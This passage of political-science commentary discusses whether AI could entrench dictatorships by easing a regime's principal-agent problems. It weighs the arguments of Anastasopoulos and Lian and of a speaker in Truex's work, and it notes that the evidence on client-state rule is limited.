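Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that better AI cannot remove false alarms, evasion or distorted reports. But a regime can last a long time with an imperfect police state. Public anger and overworked security staff would also matter less to a ruler who had machines to suppress protest and investigate suspects. Distorted information would still mislead the ruler, and there would be fewer people who might refuse orders based on it.

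A speaker in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* suggests that AI may ease the principal-agent problem, in which a government relies on people whose interests differ from its own. But earlier technology helped both organisers and governments, depending on who used it better and when, and the speaker expects AI to be similar.

A dominant power has this problem with both its own officials and its client governments. Nearly all the evidence on AI and authoritarian rule comes from single countries, above all China, and concerns only a government's control of its own people. No great power is known to have governed a group of client states through AI, so how those governments would respond must be inferred from cases like the Soviet one.
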